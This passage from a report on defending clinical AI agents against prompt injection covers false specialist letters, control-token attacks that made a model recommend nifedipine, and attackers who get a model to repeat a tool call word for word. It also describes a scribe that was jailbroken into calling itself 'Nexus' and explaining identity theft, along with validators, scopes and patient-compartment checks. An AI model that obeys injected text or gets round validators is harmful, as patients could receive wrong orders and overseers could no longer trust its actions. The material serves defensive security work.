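Detection also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel flag the whole record, and the system then gives no answer. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt a clinic could block answers by pasting an obvious command into a document.

Meta-SecAlign is the only trained defence in the comparison. On Llama, it lowered the attack success rate from 60.9% to 54.7%, but it also lowered MDAgents' accuracy on questions without an attack from 81.4% to 61.9%. These results come from one trained model in a system its developers had not designed it for, so they are weak evidence of how well the large AI companies' current training works.

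### Testing judgments against findings

The method in the last row is based on a surprising result. When a model had followed the injected passage, Sakib and colleagues separately asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported that passage. It rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time, so the models mostly had the knowledge to recognize the attack but failed to use it while answering.

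Their defence makes this check a separate step. It runs after the system has given its first answer:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a judgment. Findings are what someone reported, measured or did, such as a symptom, a blood pressure or a past operation. Judgments are diagnoses, recommendations, instructions and general medical claims. A sentence that mixes the two counts as a judgment.
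2. A larger model reads the judgments and the system's answer, and decides whether any judgment supports that answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model tests each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's answer, and its instructions tell it to ignore who supposedly made the claim.
4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again from what remains.

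In the case of the newborn exposed to HIV, the findings included the mother's detectable viral load. The record also contained the injected note recommending reassurance and a true judgment that the viral load put the baby at high risk. The judgment passed, the note failed, and the system went back to recommending zidovudine.

Much of the protection comes from separating findings from judgments. When Sakib and colleagues removed this first step, the model tested the injected passage against the whole record, which included the passage itself. The note citing expert consensus then succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, up from 10%.

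The full method cut the attack success rate against MDAgents from 26.8% to 3.7% with Qwen and from 60.9% to 7.4% with Llama, and accuracy on clean records changed by less than half a percentage point. It was less effective on the *MPIB* questions, which ask for free-text advice. MDAgents' rate of harmful answers to these questions fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen, and its rate of severely harmful answers fell from 10.0% to 2.1% with Llama.

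The method costs little, about $2 per 1,000 records at October 2026 prices. Its more serious drawback is clinical, because it also deletes true statements that the model cannot confirm. Sakib and colleagues measured this by adding a note that supported the correct answer. MDAgents with Qwen scored 89% without the note, 98% with it, and 93% with the note and the defence. On the hardest set of questions, the corresponding scores were 37%, 83% and 52%. The defence is most likely to discard a specialist's letter when the reader could not have worked out the answer alone, which is when the letter is most valuable.

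The defence also does not check whether the findings are true. Sakib and colleagues place falsified laboratory values outside the method's scope, and a false medication history would probably get through for the same reason. Their labelling instructions give "Started on aspirin 81 mg daily last month" as an example of a finding, and the metformin letter's claim that a specialist raised the dose to 1,000 mg has the same form. If it were labelled a finding, the defence would use this false claim as evidence when testing other sentences.

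### Looking for the attack in the answer

A filter could instead check the model's output for signs of manipulation, but this works poorly when the attack makes the model leave information out. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid a style guide calling for a positive, reassuring tone in the middle of each of 50 hospital discharge letters, then asked Gemma-3-27B to summarise them. In one case, the manipulated summary contained only reassurance and left out a kidney cancer that the normal summary named. A judge model that saw only the summaries flagged 2 of the 50. Two physicians who reviewed a sample of the study's answers also flagged almost none of the omissions.

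Examining Gemma's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word, worked better. A second model translated the activations into plain English for the judge to read. The judge flagged 49 of the 50 attacks and wrongly flagged one of 50 clean letters.

Another attack got past this method. It used control tokens, the special markers that normally structure a model's input, to make Gemma include the blood pressure drug nifedipine in its recommendations, and it succeeded in all 50 cases. The judge flagged none of the answers and only 7 of the translations. Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital normally does not have when it rents a commercial model through an online interface.

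### Attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments used attack texts that the researchers had written in advance. This makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker who fails can try something else. According to a 2026 article in SC Media from the security company Sophos, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against people who could adapt their attacks, and the attackers got past all 12. The article concludes that only tests with adaptive attackers are useful to a buyer.

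Sakib and colleagues did run such tests on their own method. They first designed attacks against its individual steps, such as a recommendation disguised as a finding. These succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases with the defence and 19% to 52% without it. They then had another model rewrite the injected text up to five times, with access to the system's answer after each attempt. This attacker succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. The 3.7% in the table is for attackers who try once.

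How far this applies to a hospital depends on what the attacker can see. A patient who writes through the portal gets a reply and can adjust the next message, while someone who faxes a false letter usually learns nothing about what the agent did with it. An attacker with access to the same commercial model could practise on it, though without the hospital's instructions and tools.

### Results for current frontier models

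Most of the models in the medical studies are old or small. AI companies now publish injection test results for their newest models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. These tests cover general agents that browse the web, code or operate a computer.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks | 1, 10, 100 | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
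| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1, 200 | 17.8%, 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | | 3.7%, or 0% with added safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | | 3.77% |

The rows come from different tests and do not form a trend, but the newest models resist injected instructions far better than those in the medical studies. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on the same test, Gray Swan's attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated July 24. A month earlier, Anthropic had described the 2.6% rate of another of its models, Mythos 5, as the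 best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

Repeated attempts make an injection much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that some attacks keep failing however often they are repeated, while others succeed fairly soon. The setting matters at least as much as repetition. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in coding, but when the model operated a screen, they succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, and in 57.1% even with safeguards.

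The 0% rate for Opus 5 comes from 129 browsing scenarios, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. It also depends on a feature of Anthropic's own products that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without these safeguards, the rate was 3.7%. A hospital that builds its own agent on the same model would have to supply equivalent safeguards.

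In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a simulated user tried to override its instructions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. It failed on an average of about 4% of indirect attacks, in which the hostile text arrived in emails, files or web pages. That rate is about 75 times as high. Both figures are shares of deliberate attacks, not of all the documents a model might read.

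Both companies released newer models in November, and resistance does not always improve from one version to the next. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's latest system card, quotes the company as saying it adjusted the models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that Anthropic's safeguard scores also slipped somewhat, though not enough to cause alarm. Neither finding is specifically about injection, but a hospital that has tested one version cannot assume the next will behave the same way.

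The greater weakness of these tests for clinical use is that they mostly use hidden instructions. A letter that falsely reports a higher metformin dose contains no instruction to resist, so a model with a 2% attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark might still accept the false dose nearly every time.

### Advice and executed tool calls

Lee, Clusmann, Sakib, Hauke and their colleagues all measured what a model wrote, as did *MPIB*. None of these experiments counted medication orders, so injected text could produce wrong orders in a real health record more or less often than it produces wrong advice.

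The injection success rate could be lower for orders because more steps have to go right. The attacker's text has to persist through a long run with many tool calls, and the agent has to fill in every argument correctly. In PhysicianBench, agents often wrote down an action but never placed the order. A model may also be more cautious before acting than when answering a question, although the system cards give little support for this, since injection success rates were among the highest for agents operating a screen.

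The success rate could be higher for agents because they read much more untrusted text than chatbots do, and because no one has to believe the advice before it takes effect. Some injected text also works without medical persuasion. The agents that Qiu and colleagues tested only had to send an email, and the models in *Readable Before Actionable* usually copied the planted value without evaluating it.

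The medical studies are therefore good evidence that a false clinical statement can change a model's conclusions, whether an attacker or a careless colleague wrote it. But they provide only weak evidence about how often a particular hospital's agent would issue a bad tool call. Measuring that would require attacking the agent in a test copy of the record system and counting the bad tool calls.

### Known incidents

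The best-known examples of prompt injection are still demonstrations by researchers. According to the SC Media article, no prompt injection has yet caused a large, widely understood disaster. But a Google study of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, found injected text ranging from pranks to attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A clinical agent that searches the open web could encounter such pages even if no one had targeted a hospital.

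The lack of reported cases in healthcare is only mildly reassuring. If injected text led to a wrong dose, the result would look like an ordinary medication error, and staff would have little reason to review the documents the agent had read.

In 2026, Mindgard, the security company that also tested Doctronic's chatbot, tested Heidi, an AI scribe that writes clinical notes from consultations. New Zealand's public health service, Health NZ, said 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff in emergency departments were using Heidi. Mindgard typed its prompts to the scribe, which is a different kind of attack from injecting text through clinical content. The Otago Daily Times reports that the prompts got Heidi to rewrite its own instructions. Heidi then called itself "Nexus", offered diagnostic advice that a scribe should not give, and explained how a doctor could steal a patient's identity.

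Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, replied that the company had already found and fixed the problem. He said it could not have affected users, because someone had to manipulate their own session on purpose and then choose to act on the output. He compared this to coaxing bad content out of any general-purpose AI. Health NZ called it a minor issue that had stayed within the test session and put no patient information at risk. Australian media reported that the country's medicines regulator was reviewing the tool.

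Welsh is right that this was a user jailbreaking their own session, and the test exposed no patient data. Mindgard worried that doctors might trust a diagnosis from an approved medical tool more than one from a general chatbot. That is a reasonable concern about misuse, but it has little to do with injection. Mindgard typed its prompts as the user, whereas a patient's words reach a scribe through the conversation it records, so the test did not show whether a patient could change the doctor's notes just by talking.

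## Checking tool arguments in code outside the model

Filters and training make a model less likely to act on hostile text, but they do not make it safe to run every tool call it proposes. The main alternative is to have a separate validator decide whether each call runs by first checking its arguments against the hospital's own records. An attacker may still control what the model proposes, but only calls that the validator's rules permit will run.

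Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested checking tool calls in code outside the model, using two small Qwen models that handled email, files and equipment settings. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks. The strictest validator, which limited each call to what the user's task authorised, let through 1.3% and 7.7%.

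### Older security principles

Input validation means checking every value from a web form before using it, and it applies equally to values a model fills in. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends sanitising the parameters a model generates and having back-end services check every request themselves. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a common standard for connecting models to tools, requires servers to validate all tool inputs.

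Two other principles come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on designing secure systems. Under least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs for its job. An agent that handles refills does not need a tool for emailing arbitrary addresses, and if it has no such tool, injected text cannot make it use one. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a widely used list of AI security risks, recommends enforcing complete mediation in the systems that receive the model's requests rather than relying on the model to decide what is allowed.

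Complete mediation fails if the agent has a way around the validator. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company, one of which had 12 API keys in its start-up file. An API key is a secret string that a service accepts as proof of identity, so an agent with a key to the health record could send orders to it without going through the validator. Maiti's remedy was to keep the keys in a separate program that adds them to the agent's outgoing requests and limits where those requests can go.

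### Well-formed calls and permitted calls

Most agent software already checks each call against a schema, which lists the tool's fields and the type of value each one takes. Passing this check shows only that a call is correctly formatted, as call A, the dangerous metformin order, was. *ToFu* (2026) shows that a call written by an attacker can pass too. The attacker writes a complete tool call, with arguments of their choosing, and instructs the model to repeat it word for word. The surrounding software then runs the repeated text as a genuine request.

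Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a validator for tool calls and tested it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The validator stopped 1,702 calls, of which 551 were invalid requests, such as calls to a tool the agent did not have. Most of the others were well formed but broke a company rule. For example, 268 acted on something the customer did not own, and 338 made a change the customer had not confirmed. A format check alone would have missed about two thirds of the stopped calls.

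### From proposal to execution

A validator for the metformin refill could work in this order:

1. Parse the call against a fixed schema. The validator rejects unknown tools, extra or missing fields and values of the wrong type, and does not guess what a malformed value meant.
2. Discard or replace values that the model should not supply. The clinician's identity comes from the login session, and the order's status is always "draft".
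3. Look up the relevant facts in authoritative systems, such as the patient's current prescriptions, the pharmacy on file and the hospital's drug list.
4. Run the checks on identity (whether this user may act for this patient), resource constraints (whether the order is complete and within limits), terminology (whether the codes and units are right) and workflow state (whether the action fits the current stage).
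5. Execute the call, reject it, or hold it until a person decides.
6. Log the proposed call, the facts used, the result of each check and the outcome.

Call A would fail several checks because it has the wrong patient, an excessive dose and a pharmacy not on file. Call B, the order for 1,000 mg based on a false statement in the letter, would pass unless the hospital had a rule to hold any refill that changes the dose.

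Replacing values in step 2 can be unsafe for orders. Quarkslab's fix took the patient number from the login, but a validator that did the same to call A would put an order composed for patient 1002 into patient 1001's chart. For orders, it is safer to keep the patient field and reject the call when the number doesn't match the open chart, because the rest of the order may also belong to another patient.

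Step 5 could have outcomes besides allowing and denying the call. Tallam lists six: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the call, deferring it until a condition holds, and rolling back an action that has already run. Rolling back is the least useful in medicine because it cannot remove a drug the patient has already taken.

The log is particularly useful when the rules are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 of their validator's decisions from its records and got the same result every time. After a wrong order, a hospital could use a replay to find out whether a rule was missing or a lookup had returned a false value.

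### The rule for running a call

The procedure amounts to one condition, a conjunction in which every part must be true:

```
run(c)  ⇔  S(c) ∧ I(c,F) ∧ R(c,F) ∧ T(c,F) ∧ W(c,F) ∧ E(c,F)
```

c is the call after step 2, and F is the set of facts the validator looked up. S means the call fits the schema. I, R, T and W mean it passes the identity, resource, terminology and workflow checks, and E means every lookup and check finished without an error. If any part is false, the call does not run. The validator holds it if a person could supply what is missing, such as an approval, and otherwise rejects it.

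A tool call must pass every check, unlike with a risk score, where several reassuring features can outweigh an alarming one. A call that names the wrong patient therefore fails even if its drug code is correct.

The default is also to reject anything the rules do not mention. In Sankar and colleagues' version, a call must meet every requirement, break no prohibition, and have at least one rule that explicitly permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder justified this default on the grounds that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a hospital forgets to permit a legitimate action, a clinician soon finds that it fails and complains, but if the hospital instead lists forbidden actions and leaves one out, that action goes through and perhaps nobody notices.

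The last term, E, matters because some safety rules require something to be absent. If a rule requires the patient to have no recorded allergy to the drug, and the allergy lookup times out and returns an empty list, the rule appears to be satisfied. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating an error as different from "false" and rejecting the call whenever data is missing or malformed.

Requiring every check to pass also blocks more legitimate calls. If five checks each wrongly block 2% of these calls, and their errors are independent, together they block almost 10%.

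How well a check is written matters as much as having one. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 variants of harmful calls, with tricks such as extra recipients, lookalike addresses and numbers sent as text. A list of allowed tools would have let through 27 of them, simple argument checks 18, and carefully written argument checks 6. The validator that limited calls to the user's task would have let through one. In a simulation, the simple and careful checks did equally well against an attacker who made a single attempt. Against an attacker who kept trying new variants, the simple checks failed in 85% of cases and the careful checks in 31%.

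### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if the attacker cannot change its result by changing what the model reads, so it cannot rely on the model's own explanation. In one of Sankar and colleagues' examples, a note planted in a tool's output stated that a customer had already approved an exchange, and the unprotected agent charged the price difference to the attacker's gift card. Their validator ignored the note and looked for the customer's confirmation from a separate, trusted screen. A "reason for order" field that the model fills in can help a clinician who reads it later, but the validator should not count it as evidence.

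The check also cannot rely on text that the attacker may have written, even if the text comes from a trusted system. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing such rules, notes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return an attacker's words. For example, a hospital's secure document store may hold a forged letter. A validator should therefore prefer structured entries made by identified staff, such as a signed prescription. These are better evidence but can still be wrong, because a clinician may have copied the dose from the forged letter.

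The agent also must not be able to change the rules or approve its own actions. In *Agenra*'s design, the agent can request an action but has no access to the functions that edit policy or record a reviewer's approval.

Finally, the validator has to look up the facts itself when it makes its decision. A medication list that the agent fetched twenty steps earlier may be out of date, or the agent may have altered it.

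### Reads as well as writes

Searches, which make up most of an agent's calls, need checking as well as the calls that change something, because a search can disclose records and bring hostile text into the model's history. Maiti warns that without limits on which rows and columns an agent can query, a manipulated agent could return unrestricted patient data.

The validator should confirm that each search names a patient whose records the user may see, because a search for sodium results that names no patient could return results for every patient. It should also check the results before the model receives them, in case a document contains another patient's data.

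These checks have to be automatic. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model turned an airline's written policy into rules, and one rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, such as checking a flight's status. With a rule like this in a hospital, clinicians would soon learn to click "yes" without reading.

### Changes between the check and the action

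A record can change after the validator checks it. The validator might find an active metformin prescription at 9:00, but a doctor might stop the drug at 9:01 because of a new kidney result, just before the refill goes through. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the flaw is common in agents that browse the web, because a page can change after the agent plans a click and before it clicks.

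The first study of this flaw in language-model agents, *Mind the Gap* (2025), tried three remedies: rewriting the prompt, monitoring for risky pairs of calls, and combining the check and the action into one tool so that nothing can happen between them. Together they reduced the share of runs with the flaw only from 12% to 8%. Combining the check and the action is the most relevant remedy for a hospital, because the model no longer controls the time between them.

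Sankar and colleagues use version numbers in their validator. It stores a fingerprint of the data behind each decision and accepts a customer's confirmation only for that exact call and that version of the data. Under the same rule, a clinician's approval of a refill would lapse if the prescription changed afterward.

Their validator also records each call before it runs. If a single-use action, such as sending a refill, gets no reply, it stays blocked until someone finds out what happened to the first attempt. Otherwise the agent might send the refill again, and the patient could receive two supplies.

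### What to tell the model after a rejection

When a refusal gives no reason, the agent often tries the same call again. *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal to amend the Model Context Protocol standard, argues that the model should receive the details of failed argument checks so that it can correct itself. Sankar and colleagues compared a denial that gave no reason with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. The fuller message reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. That share is still low, partly because many of the denied actions were never permissible.

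The validator's rejection message goes to a model that may be following an attacker's text, so it should not include anything the user is not allowed to see. For call A, "the patient does not match the open chart" is enough. The wording should be the same whether or not patient 1002 exists, so that an attacker can't use the errors to find valid patient numbers. The validator should also stop the run and alert someone after a few rejections, since an attacker who can keep trying will learn what the validator allows.

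Suggesting a corrected value is riskier. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the nearest permitted call, and it found one for 88 of 252 calls that had failed because of an argument. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method, which is harmless. But cutting a 5,000 mg dose to the highest permitted dose would create an order that no clinician had chosen, so the message should send the agent back to the existing prescription.

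### How many safety rules code can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, provide the most direct evidence of how much this approach can cover. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents. Developers can only write checks for rules that have been stated, but 49 of the benchmarks gave the agent no rules, and another 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven stated rules precisely enough to verify, and the other five were unclear.

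The researchers then classified each rule in three benchmarks by whether ordinary code could enforce it. τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which tests an in-car voice assistant, came with written policies. The EHR benchmark MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues created one. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. It could enforce 42 of 51 in τ²-bench and 17 of 18 in CAR-bench, but only 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench.

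They considered six kinds of check. The examples in the table apply them to the refill.

| Kind of check | What it does | Example for a refill |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Compares arguments with known facts before the call runs | The prescription belongs to this patient |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output in the wrong form | The order has a drug, dose and frequency |
| Temporal logic | Requires events in a certain order | The agent has looked up kidney function |
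| Information flow | Controls where data can go | Another patient's results never reach the agent |
| User confirmation | Has the program, not the model, ask for approval | A clinician confirms the order on a fixed screen |
| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with set text | The patient receives a standard refill notice |

Most of the enforceable rules needed only simple code. API validation alone covered 81% of them in τ²-bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in the medical benchmark. Only five rules, all medical, required temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build. The rules that code could not enforce mostly concerned tone, made-up information, following a set procedure, or common-sense judgements.

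The last part of the study ran agents with the full policy in their instructions, with and without the checks.

| Tasks | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
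| MedAgentBench, generic web requests | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, eight dedicated tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Task completion rose in every comparison, but the increase was statistically significant only for CAR-bench and for MedAgentBench with dedicated tools. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked call stops the agent from finishing with a wrong result and gives it a reason to try something else. They also wrote 50 medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. Without checks, the agent broke the rule in 78% of runs with generic requests and 62% with dedicated tools.

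With the checks on, the violation rate was zero throughout by definition, because the researchers counted a violation whenever a check would have blocked the call. The useful findings are how often agents broke rules they had been given, and that enforcing the rules did not reduce the number of tasks they completed.

Some of the checks were also less independent of the model than a hospital would want. Six of the eight medical tools gained an extra argument that the model filled in. In the airline version, the cancellation tool gained a customer number, and the code checked that it belonged to the ticket's owner. A manipulated agent could pass this check by supplying the owner's number, unless other code tied that number to the login.

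### Rules written by a model

The medical result depends on a policy that no clinician wrote. GPT-5.2 produced 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. An automated hazard analysis with GPT-5 then suggested 5,138 more, which Hong and colleagues sampled and merged down to 38. Of the resulting 88 rules, 31 were out of scope, some because the available tools made them impossible. The figure of 34 out of 57 is therefore a rough indication of what code can enforce in medicine, since experts might have written quite different rules.

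The experiment also covered only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers did not have, such as the appropriate dosage units for different drugs. The omitted rules include some of the most important checks on a medication order.

Yu and colleagues show that model-written rules can block legitimate tool calls if developers enforce them without testing. When a model extracted candidate rules from written policies, 37% of the airline's rules and 13% of the shop's had structural defects. One required the user to authenticate before any action, which blocked the two lookup tools that performed the authentication. Automatic checks of the rules against the tools' schemas caught these defects. The researchers also replayed the rules on recorded runs to find any that were well formed but unreasonable.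 One would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in runs that had succeeded. A hospital could likewise replay a rule on past refills before turning it on.

Even a tested rule may be the wrong one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, points out that a deterministic check can still be incorrect, and *Agenra* adds that a validator can enforce only the rules someone has written.

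### The cost in usefulness

Hong and colleagues' results are evidence against the usual objection that strict checks make an agent useless, and so are Sankar and colleagues' results on τ²-bench. In the latter, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the validator and 70.9% when it explained its denials, a difference that could be chance. When the validator denied calls without explanation, completion fell to 68.9%, a small but statistically significant drop.

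Sankar and colleagues got a much worse result on DTap, a set of attacks on agents in fields that include medicine and finance. When they let the agents read but not write, the success rate of direct injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Completion did not change in the telecom tasks, which rarely needed writes. Some medical attacks still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time, because they needed only a harmful reply and the validator checked only tool calls. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff. Full enforcement reduced attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool.

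*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the objection. Li and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks make defences look better than they are because the tasks are too predictable. In AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included helpful third-party instructions for the agent to find as it works. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without a defence, 30% with DRIFT, 7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, so it cannot add a step that only becomes necessary later. On AgentDojo, CaMeL had solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

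These failures come mainly from defences that decide what to allow task by task. A hospital's fixed rules do not require predicting the agent's plan. For example, a rule that a refill must match an active prescription works the same way whether the agent planned the refill from the start or found the request in a message. Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removed the option of holding a call for approval. In a clinic, reviewing a held order takes a clinician some time, but the patient can still get the drug.

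But fixed rules still have this problem when a legitimate value appears only in an outside document. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Yu and colleagues tested a rule that let the agent pay only accounts the user had named or paid before. Attack success fell from 46.5% to zero, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one task, the rule refused payment of a bill because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. Hong and colleagues did not measure task completion under attack, so their results do not settle this question.

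Such requests are common in the benchmark that Li and colleagues built. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark of injection defences, classifies its 60 tasks and finds that the user's request fully specifies only 18. In 30, the agent has to find some of the values by reading, and in the other 12 it has to find out what to do. A clinician who tells an agent to deal with a refill request also doesn't specify the drug, dose or pharmacy. For a routine refill, the validator can check all three against the existing prescription and the pharmacy on file, so strict rules cause little delay. A genuine change of dose that appears only in a specialist's letter would have to wait for someone to confirm it.

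## Checking identity and permission

Four parties matter when an agent calls a tool: the person who asked for the work, the agent itself, the patient concerned, and the recipient of anything that leaves the system. A login establishes only who the person is. If the validator relies on the model to identify any of the other three, injected text can change the identity it receives. For example, when a nurse uses the agent to work through a clinic's inbox and reaches the metformin refill, the validator could get each identity from a source the model cannot alter.

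| Identity | In the refill | Trusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The nurse | The nurse's login |
| Agent | The refill agent | The agent's own credential |
| Patient | Patient 1001 | The message or chart that the nurse opened |
| Recipient | Pharmacy PH-17 | The pharmacy on file |

The outside clinic that wrote the letter is not in the table because it has no authority over the refill, though its letter may contain useful information.

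The Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* (2026), a draft specification for sharing health records between organisations, also distinguishes between the patient, the requester and the software. Many requesters may use the same company's software, so identifying the software does not show who made the request. The draft treats AI agents like any other software and leaves each hospital or network to decide whether to admit them.

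### Taking the patient from the session

A developer can keep the model from choosing the patient in two ways. The first is to remove the patient identifier from the tool's arguments and have ordinary code add it from the session. This suits searches, because a search for the latest kidney test can then return only patient 1001's. The second, which is safer for orders, is to let the model fill in the identifier and reject the call if it doesn't match the session's. A rejected call also leaves evidence of a possible attack, whereas a search tool with no patient argument returns patient 1001's results even if the agent was searching for patient 1002's.

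Some calls identify a patient indirectly. A tool that renews a prescription may take only a prescription number, and that prescription could belong to patient 1002. The validator must therefore look up the owner of every record in a call, including appointments, documents and message threads.

The session's patient identity also needs to come from a reliable source. For a portal message, the software can take the patient from the login used to send it and ignore any name in the text. A fax has no login, so a staff member has to match it to a chart. If they open the wrong chart, the session and the call will both list the same wrong patient, and the check will pass. An agent that processes multiple messages should start a new session with an empty history for each one, so that text in one patient's letter cannot affect another patient's order.

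Telling the model who sent a message gives weaker protection. The software that runs Maiti's nine agents wraps every incoming message in an envelope containing the sender's identity, the channel and the time, and the agents have instructions to trust nothing else about the sender. This responds to an earlier experiment in which an outsider took control of an agent by changing their display name to match its owner's. Maiti considers such instructions the most brittle of the planned defences because they work only if the model follows them. A validator can instead read the sender's identity directly from the envelope.

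### Launch context and scopes

Hospitals already have a standard way to tell an app which patient it is working on. SMART on FHIR governs how apps connect to health records, and HL7's *SMART App Launch*, published by the organisation that maintains FHIR, sets out the process. For an app that opens inside the EHR, it works roughly like this:

1. The nurse starts the agent from patient 1001's chart, and the EHR gives the app a code for that session.
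2. The app sends the code to the EHR's authorisation server and requests permissions, called scopes.
3. The server returns an access token, which the app must attach to later requests, together with the launch context, such as `"patient": "1001"`.
4. When the app uses a patient-level scope, the server limits it to patient 1001.

The patient number goes from the EHR to the app's code without passing through the model. The code should keep the access token away from the model too.

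A scope's prefix sets whose data it covers. `patient/` covers the patient in the launch context, `user/` covers everything the logged-in user may access, and `system/` covers whatever the hospital has approved for software that runs without a user. The rest of the scope names the resource type and gives a letter for each permitted action (create, read, update, delete or search). A refill agent might need `patient/MedicationRequest.crs`, to create, read and search medication orders, and `patient/Observation.rs`, to read and search test results. If the agent had only these scopes, the server would refuse its request for patient 1002's orders, whatever the model had read. With `user/` scopes, injected text could lead the agent to any chart the nurse may open.

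Scopes are too coarse to control the content of an order. In HL7's example, an app that needs to add blood pressure readings gets a scope that also lets it add every other kind of observation. Similarly, permission to create medication orders covers every drug and every dose. Developers can narrow a scope with a filter, such as one for laboratory results only, but HL7 still classes the more complex filters as experimental. A wildcard scope also covers types of data that the hospital adds later, such as genetic results.

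Scopes also never give an app more access than the user has. When the user's access is limited, the server may refuse a search, or it may return a normal response with some results left out. Missing results are dangerous when a rule requires something to be absent, such as an allergy, because an empty list could mean only that the user isn't allowed to see the entries. A hospital could avoid this ambiguity by giving the validator its own read-only credential with full access to allergy records.

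An app can also request `offline_access`, which lets it renew its token after the user has logged out. An agent that handles one refill while a nurse watches doesn't need this.

### The patient compartment

To enforce a patient-level scope, the server needs a rule for which resources belong to a patient. FHIR calls this set the patient compartment, and HL7 defines its membership separately for each type of resource. For example, a medication order belongs if the patient is its subject, and a message belongs if the patient is its subject, sender or recipient.

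This makes compartment membership a poor check for outgoing messages. A message about patient 1002 addressed to patient 1001 is in both patients' compartments, so it would pass a simple membership test even though it discloses 1002's information to 1001. For anything the agent writes, the validator should compare the subject with the session and check the recipient separately.

HL7's *Resource CompartmentDefinition* warns that compartments may not be enough for access control. Raw files, such as the PDF of a scanned letter, can be stored as Binary resources, which are outside the patient compartment even though they may hold private data. A search that asks for linked resources may also return some from outside the compartment. If a hospital has linked two records for the same person without merging them, a search of one record's compartment does not return what is in the other's, so it could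 miss an allergy.

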